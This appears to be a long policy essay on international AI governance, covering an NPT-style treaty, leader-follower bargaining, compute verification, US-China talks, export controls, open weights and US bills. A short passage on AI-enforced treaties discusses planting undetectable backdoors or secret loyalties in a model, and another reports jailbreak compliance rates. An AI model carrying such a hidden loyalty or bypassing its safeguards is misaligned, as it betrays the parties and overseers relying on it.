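The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 limits the danger from nuclear weapons by writing a difference between states into law. It recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only the countries that tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept international inspections. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers must negotiate disarmament.

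In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. Nine have them now. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty helped limit their spread by giving countries a way to reassure one another. South Africa dismantled six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991. Other things also helped, including American protection of Germany and Japan.

The treaty's inequality has lasted too. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today, but none of the five recognised nuclear powers has disarmed. The treaty was due to run for 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, so the lower status that non-nuclear countries had accepted no longer had an end date. Members can still leave on three months' notice. India never joined, objecting that the treaty discriminated against countries without the bomb.

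A similar treaty for AI could harm the excluded countries much more. Germany and Japan became rich without nuclear weapons, but a country that gave up the best AI might also give up much of its growth, because a model that can design a weapon may also be able to design medicines and run factories. The treaty's unequal rules would then widen the economic gap every year. MacAskill's proposal to offer cheap access and a share of the profits addresses this, as the right to peaceful nuclear technology did, but recipients would depend on a project in which the United States had most of the votes.

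### Why it is hard to agree once someone is winning

A country that is more likely to win the race gives up more by halting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries are racing, safe AGI is worth 100, and the winner takes all of it, but the race carries a 20% risk of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. A country with probability p of finishing first then expects 80p from racing. Together the two countries expect 80, whereas an agreement that removed the risk would give them 100 to divide.

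| Leader's chance of finishing first | Least the leader would accept | Least the follower would accept | Would both accept 50 each? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 40 | Yes |
| 60% | 48 | 32 | Yes |
| 75% | 60 | 20 | No |
| 95% | 76 | 4 | No |

Both sides will accept equal terms only while neither has more than a 62.5% chance of winning. Uncertainty about who will lead can therefore make agreement easier, as long as the two sides agree on the odds. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each will demand at least 56 out of 100, and their demands will total at least 112, which is more than there is to divide.

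Good measurements of the gap could make an agreement more likely by correcting a follower's false confidence, or less likely by showing a leader that it no longer needs to accept equal terms.

When the leader has a 75% chance of winning, both sides would still prefer a 70–30 split to a race. But the follower has to give up racing now in exchange for benefits later, when the leader may be too strong for anyone to force it to deliver them. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for a promise by Russia, Britain and the United States to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea 20 years later. Ukraine had never had full control of the weapons, so it may have given up less than it seems, but its experience is still a warning about trading a means of defence for a promise.

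If a follower waits to negotiate until it has no chance of catching up, it can offer the leader little by signing an agreement. The leader is no longer in a race, so it can slow down for safety whenever it likes. The follower might still win concessions by threatening sabotage, or by controlling a machine or mineral that the leader can't replace.

The leader also worries that the follower will catch up during negotiations. If the leader stopped and the follower kept learning from it, the follower would close half the gap in six months at the rate of copying Gan assumed. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they think another country would catch up in perhaps two years.

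### Could anyone cheat?

Compute is easier to monitor than ideas because few companies can make advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. Inspectors could still miss a violation at a site they know about. If a secret training run at a declared site takes six months and inspectors visit a random 5% of declared sites each month, they have a 26% chance of visiting that site before the run ends. If they visit 20% each month, the chance is 74%.

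Undeclared sites are harder to monitor. Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities but missed its secret weapons programme, some of which was at the same complex. The Soviet Union joined a ban on biological weapons that had no inspections, and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

Smaller AI projects would be easier to hide. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in six months would take about 6,300 H100 chips and perhaps nine megawatts of electricity. Reaching MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time would take about 63 chips. These would cost $2 million and use about as much power as 75 American homes, so they would be unlikely to be detected by satellite.

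MIRI's agreement would therefore require members to find existing chips as well as track new ones from the factory. Governments would combine sales records, electricity data, intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. They would have a lot to find. American prosecutors say a Supermicro co-founder helped divert $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and that sum would buy about 80,000 H100s at 2025 prices. Chinese officials would help with the search under the agreement, which they have no reason to do now. But Scher and colleagues admit that inspections could leak sensitive information, and the leader has more secrets to lose.

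A country could also cheat openly by expelling the inspectors. With 100,000 chips in one data centre, it could do 10²⁴ operations in under three hours and 10²⁶ in less than two weeks. Other members would have that long to respond. Other countries had almost four years to stop North Korea from testing a bomb after it announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it tested one in October 2006.

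Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen the warning time to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose to keep both so that people could go on using existing AI, and are optimistic that strong verification and political will would be enough. That seems a hopeful view of an agreement that might give governments only days to act.

Effective enforcement could also be dangerous. A body able to find and shut down any data centre on Earth could use that power to lock in its own values, as Hanson warned about MacAskill's earlier proposals.

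Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might otherwise control superintelligence. They would keep the authority narrow and divide it among several countries. MacAskill expects a coalition to demand more checks than a single government would, because each member fears the others. These replies are strongest for readers who already think that superintelligence is near and would concentrate power. Someone who expects AI to spread widely without a treaty has more reason to fear the enforcer. Dividing authority between the United States and China would also do little to protect countries that both were willing to sacrifice.

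### Treaties that AI would enforce

Arms treaties usually end when a government changes its mind. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, 30 years after signing it, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. A treaty with a 2% chance of failing each year has a 13% chance of lasting a century.

AI could make a treaty much harder to abandon. The parties could train a system to carry out the terms, then give it control of something they all need, such as the power supply to their data centres. The methods that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe for preserving an institution's goals could also preserve the treaty's terms. If the yearly risk of failure fell to 0.01%, the treaty would have a 99% chance of lasting a century and a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years.

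An enforcer that the leader could not overrule could hold the leader to its promises even after it grew stronger. A leader might accept a 70 to 30 split today, for example, and be unable to take back the follower's 30 percent later. But the parties would have to build the enforcer while the follower was still strong enough to insist on it, and the AI that makes the enforcer possible may also put the leader too far ahead to catch.

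Before two rivals could rely on an AI to enforce an agreement, they would have to solve the alignment problem, at least well enough for a system with a limited job. Each side would also have to make sure that the other had not given the AI a secret loyalty. Shafi Goldwasser and three other computer scientists proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no practical test can find. Both sides would therefore have to watch the training, agree on the data, and rerun parts of the calculation on their own machines. If the side that was behind had much weaker experts and AI, it might not understand what it was watching.

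An AI enforcer would need hardware that neither side could tamper with, enough force to punish violations but not enough to rule, and a way to interpret the terms in situations nobody foresaw. Mistakes in the original bargain would be much harder to correct than in an ordinary treaty, so the parties could include an expiry date or a schedule that raised the weaker side's share over time. Without such a provision, the treaty might hold its weaker members to unequal terms permanently and take away their right to leave. The 1995 extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also made unequal terms indefinite for countries without nuclear weapons, but it let them keep the right to withdraw.

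### Where American and Chinese talks stand

No agreement between the United States and China limits how capable either country's AI may become. Their first notable agreement on AI concerned nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes a November 2024 meeting in Lima where Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use the weapons.

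Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026, including at a summit in Beijing in May. According to a contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, one of the summit's less noticed achievements was that the two countries began building institutions to address shared vulnerabilities. The summit also created a Board of Trade, but the board seems to exclude AI and advanced chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

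In New York, US and Chinese officials then discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) calls the September talks the two countries' first AI dialogue, but their officials had already met about AI in Geneva in 2024.

During Xi's visit to Washington in late September, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence". The Trump administration uses that term for AI in general, so the talks aren't necessarily about AI far beyond human ability.

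On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, much as the bargaining example would predict for a country that thinks it is winning. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

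The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States tightened its chip controls. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", and the second would cover far fewer cases. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports Xi's call to keep AI under human control but mentions no military agreement. Neither account describes a way to check whether a person or a machine made a decision.

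At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). He and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. George Chen, a consultant, thinks easier deals on farm goods could build trust first (quoted in Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

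An incident channel could still prevent a misunderstanding from starting a war. It resembles the early steps in MIRI's plan, which starts with transparency and confidence-building and adds limits later. The American and Soviet governments set up their hotline in 1963 and signed their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles nine years later. If AI research speeds up as Lifland and colleagues expect, the American and Chinese governments will have less time than that to get from a channel to an agreement on limits.

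### What other countries have proposed

Most governments outside the two powers have worked through international organisations. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly approved a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments, after negotiations led by Costa Rica and Spain. The panel can tell countries without AI laboratories what is coming, but it has no power to limit anyone. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention is legally binding, but it exempts national defence and lets governments exclude national security, where a decisive lead would matter most.

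Austria has led a campaign for rules on autonomous weapons. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN resolution to continue talks on them, with only Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. Such rules might protect a weak country from one use of a rival's AI without narrowing the gap in AI capability between the two.

Other governments want to avoid depending on either power. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in January 2026 that his country was working with like-minded democracies so that they would not have to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies. MacAskill suggests that these democracies go further and form a bloc before they negotiate with the United States. The bloc could threaten to withhold the machines and parts that American chips depend on, or to build its own AGI, as European governments backed Airbus to compete with Boeing. The UN panel,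 the European convention and the campaign on autonomous weapons do not use that leverage.

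## Who should be allowed to use the strongest systems, and on what safety conditions?

Without a treaty, companies and national governments decide who can use the strongest systems. A model that finds security holes can help a hospital repair its software, but it can also help a gang break in and demand a ransom. Restricting access keeps the model from the gang and makes it harder for rivals to steal or distil, but people who can't use it fall further behind those who can. Wide access narrows that gap but lets the gang use the model too.

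Restricting access to a model can help even the people it excludes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company needs three months with a new model to repair its software, and that attackers get an equally good open-weight model after five months. A company with immediate access finishes two months before the attackers get their model, while one that waits four months for access is vulnerable for two months. If everyone, including attackers, had got access on the same day, both companies would have been vulnerable for three months. The second company is safer with the restriction, though worse off than the first. If it had to wait more than five months, open access would have been better for it.

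### Choosing the first users

Anthropic used staged release in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview to a handful of partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI had a similar group, Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model. According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report that ChinaTechNews republished, the companies chose the partners themselves and often included major business customers. Including them makes sense if the aim is to protect software that millions of people use, but a small hospital or a foreign water company had to hope that its suppliers had been chosen.

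Anthropic later began offering two versions of one model. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Claude Fable 5, from June, as the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's November announcement of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 describes the same arrangement. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

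Withholding only a model's harmful skills widens the power gap much less than withholding the whole model. A shipping firm in Chile still gets the same help with contracts and code as a bank in New York. But developers can't always separate harmful skills from useful ones, and a safeguard that blocks work on viruses may also block work on vaccines. Skill at AI research may be especially hard to withhold, because much of it is ordinary programming.

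### Government access first

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under it, the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order calls this voluntary and says it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

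The order would also widen access within the United States by directing agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It doesn't mention allied governments.

The Commerce Department went much further ten days later. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the department required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for all its customers, including Americans. They came back on 1 July.

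The directive made no exception for allies, so a German carmaker needed a licence just as a Chinese laboratory did. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* connects the American measures to AI sovereignty, a country's ability to rely on AI that it controls. Governments had faced a similar problem with satellite navigation. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, which limited its accuracy to about 100 metres. The European Union and China built their own systems, partly to avoid depending on a signal that Washington could withhold. China completed its global network in 2020, 20 years after launching its first navigation satellites, which is too long for a country that expects AI to take over AI research within two years.

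On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk consultancy RANE, quotes the company's objection to making such a process "the long-term default". It also warns that these limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell their models abroad. A customer who lost access to Fable in June could turn to GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released that month.

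According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. By mid-July, CNBC's sources said officials were also deciding which companies could use new models early. A White House official told CNBC the government doesn't approve releases.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result a licensing system in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reaches the same conclusion. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the action against Anthropic arbitrary and suggests that it had more to do with the company's dispute with the Pentagon than with the model. The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may have had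 a legitimate reason to act, but wants public rules and court review.

Secrecy makes favouritism possible. The think tank imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think such exclusive access is one of three things that would make a coup easier. The administration reportedly finished its framework in August, but hadn't published it when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments. If it does, allied governments can't read the rules that determine their access.

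### Selling chips or withholding them

Chip controls limit how much AI a country can train and run, whichever models it has. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department relaxed them and began deciding case by case whether to license sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X chips to China, instead of presuming it would refuse. The United States also collects a 25% tariff on covered chips bound for China. According to the legal publication Lawfare, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argues that if Chinese AI runs on American chips, the United States keeps some leverage and China has less reason to build its own chips.

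That leverage would act slowly. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that chips lose 30% of their value each year. At that rate, a country cut off from new chips would still have about half the value of its stock after two years. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to take over AI research sooner than that. In that case, the chips China already owned would matter more than the threat to stop selling it new ones.

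Anthropic wants tighter controls. In response to Sacks's argument about incentives, it says China started its main chip programmes years before the United States restricted sales. It also expects China to struggle to make chips in quantity without the most advanced lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory. Selling H200s to China would relieve the resulting chip shortage at once, while any effect on China's own chip industry would take years.

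Congress has been moving towards Anthropic's position. The U.S. Senate's bipartisan *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions* bill would require licences to export certain chips, send them on to a third country or transfer them within a country. The administration also tightened its chip controls in November. In early December members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about allegations that its chips had reached China through a company named Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion, and a sales rule can't do much if the seller doesn't know where its chips end up.

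### China's draft controls

China proposed controls of its own on 16 October, covering 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that they would apply to deploying a restricted model overseas, but not to using one through a website, app or API. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

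Under China's draft, an Indonesian bank could use a restricted Chinese model over the internet, but would need China's permission to install it in its own data centre. The American directive of June treated even remote use as an export. China's draft would leave more foreigners with access, but they would depend on computers that someone in China could switch off.

The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. It also promises simplified licensing for open-source exports, but the government could still refuse a license. A country that relies on free Chinese models could therefore lose access to new ones just as they became good enough to automate research. Anthropic noted in May that Chinese laboratories already seemed to be keeping their best models proprietary, though Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July was a large exception.

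### Open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, neither the developer nor its government can take them back, as Khawam points out. An open-weight model therefore gives a follower more dependable access than a contract does. At half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes, which fits on 18 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. These chips would cost about $560,000 at 2025 prices. Most governments could afford that, though serving a whole population would take far more chips.

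The same release also gives the model to criminals, who can remove its safeguards. Some Chinese models had weak safeguards to begin with. Anthropic cites CAISI tests in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic also worries that a release can't be reversed, which would apply equally to an American model.

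Open weights give a country permanent access to one model, but not to its successors. A country could run Kimi K3 for years without learning how to train the next model, and so could stay permanently behind.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress is considering three bills that would replace informal pressure on AI companies with written rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

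| | FRONTIER Act, revised version | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Main condition | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or external use |
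| Status on 4 December 2026 | Proposed, not law | Proposed, not law | Discussion draft |

Republican Jay Obernolte co-led the first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, but hasn't formally joined the revised bill. The July version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would have extended to training as well as release, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that the July version would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures.

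Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a press release that Targeted News Service carried. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. Its sponsors promise fines for violations and emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

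None of the bills is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, but President Trump can still veto what they pass. Meanwhile, a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

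Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, most of its rules might come too late. They would take effect 18 months after passage, though the emergency power would start almost immediately. If the act became law at the end of March 2027, most of its rules would apply from the end of September 2028, half a year after OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

Amodei would also require developers to protect their models' weights, test their own defences and work with the government against the most capable attackers. Better security keeps a dangerous model from criminals and preserves the developer's lead over China. Most other countries lose little from it, because they couldn't have stolen or improved the model anyway.

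He also warns against detailed rules. Under Anthropic's own safety policy, he writes, minor requirements can take 95% of the effort while the company misses some of the largest risks. This is a reasonable argument for flexible standards, but it also serves the interests of a company that would have to obey them. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now.

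### A research model that nobody can buy

A company that automates AI research might never release the model that does it. The company could run thousands of copies on its own research and sell only weaker models, earning money without giving rivals anything worth distilling.

Rules about release would barely affect such a company. Under the executive order, the government gets access to a model before its developer's planned release to other partners, but a model kept inside the company has no planned release. The order also classifies models by their hacking ability rather than their skill at AI research. A model that excelled at research would probably hack well too, but the government would still depend on its developer to volunteer it.

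Testing before release can widen the gap between a developer and everyone else. Suppose a company's researchers start using a new model immediately, the government examines it for 30 days, and selected partners then use it for 60 days before the public gets access. The researchers have a 90-day head start on the public. Testing before internal use would delay the researchers too.

The SAFE AI Act would require that. It would also let CAISI make companies keep meaningful human oversight and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, which would slow the leading company. The bill would give government staff a close view of the model, but no one outside the company would gain a right to use it. Such access could reduce the company's power over the state and increase the state's power over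 everyone else.

A government could go further and make the company share its model. In 1956 an antitrust settlement required the American telephone monopoly, AT&T, to license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, for free to most other American companies. Economists later found that small, young companies built on the patents the most. A similar order for a research model would prevent one company from getting far ahead of the others. But it would also multiply the number of laboratories that could start an intelligence explosion, and it would not cover foreign companies.

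### Would common standards slow the leader?

An American law limiting how fast AI capabilities may grow would slow American companies, which are ahead, and let Chinese companies close the gap unless China adopted a similar limit. This gives those who are behind a reason to welcome American safety rules and American officials a reason to resist them.

Anthropic would rather the United States secure a larger lead before negotiating with China, because it expects talks to go best while the United States has a large advantage. It also argues that companies in a close race skip safety tests and that governments hesitate to regulate them. By its account, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, so we can't assume they will restrain themselves voluntarily. But a larger lead also gives the United States less reason to accept limits on itself,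 as Trump's reluctance to add guardrails suggests.

Safety standards can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. If a chip does 10¹⁵ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training a model with 10²⁶ operations costs about $56 million. If the required tests cost $10 million to pass, they add 18% to the cost of that run but only 1% to the cost of a billion-dollar one. A compute threshold exempts developers who stay well behind the frontier, but anyone trying to catch up has to cross it and pay for the tests.

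The same can happen to countries. Amodei's coalition would share chips only with members that met its standards. If those standards included protecting data centres from Chinese or Russian intelligence, many poor countries would fail, even if their intentions were peaceful. Paying for their security would keep the standard from excluding them.

### Sharing income and sharing capability

A country that can't use the strongest AI could still receive some of the wealth that AI produces. MacAskill's joint project would give free shares to countries that agreed not to train frontier models. Amodei wants coalition members to coordinate their trade and regulation so that the benefits spread faster. If they aligned their rules for approving medicines, for example, AI-designed drugs could reach patients sooner. Such plans could make people much richer and healthier without making them any less dependent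 on whoever controls the AI.

| What the leader shares | What the recipient can do | What the leader can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Buy whatever others will sell | All later payments |
| Use of a model over the internet | Run firms, hospitals and offices with it | The model, within hours |
| Model weights and chips | Keep using that model after a quarrel | New chips, repairs and later models |
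| Training methods and chipmaking knowledge | Build its own next model | Only future help |

Further down the table, the recipient becomes more independent and misuse becomes harder to prevent. Export controls also determine whether a country can turn income into capability. A country receiving $50 billion a year from profit sharing could buy a huge number of chips if the leader sold them. If the leader refused, the country could still buy food, houses and medicine, but it would be no closer to restoring the balance of power.

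Governments are already trying to spread compute. India's government rents tens of thousands of AI chips to researchers and start-ups at subsidised prices. The Trump administration promotes exports of the whole American "AI technology stack", from chips to models. Amodei objects to treating AI mainly as a matter of trade policy, because he expects it to reshape military power. Importing countries worry that a data centre on their soil adds little to their independence if an American company operates it and can turn off its models, as Anthropic did in June.

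Nuclear power offers a precedent for guaranteeing access to a technology without sharing the ability to produce it. Since 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose suppliers cut them off for political reasons. A country that trusts the reserve has less need to enrich its own uranium, a process that can also produce material for a bomb. An AI version might keep chips and model weights in several neutral countries. But reactor fuel stays useful for decades, while a model is well behind after seven months, so the reserve would need a steady supply of new models from whoever leads in AI, who could stop providing them at any time.

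Guarantees can also apply between citizens and their own government. Amodei proposes a right to equally good AI in legal and regulatory disputes, which he would write into administrative law or treat as part of due process or the right to a lawyer. A tax office with early access to a covered model would then have to give the accused taxpayer access to an equally good one, or use an older model for that case. The rule wouldn't require the government to release its best systems to everyone, so it would add little risk of misuse. But it would apply only once the government took action against someone, so the police could still use a stronger model to decide whom to investigate.
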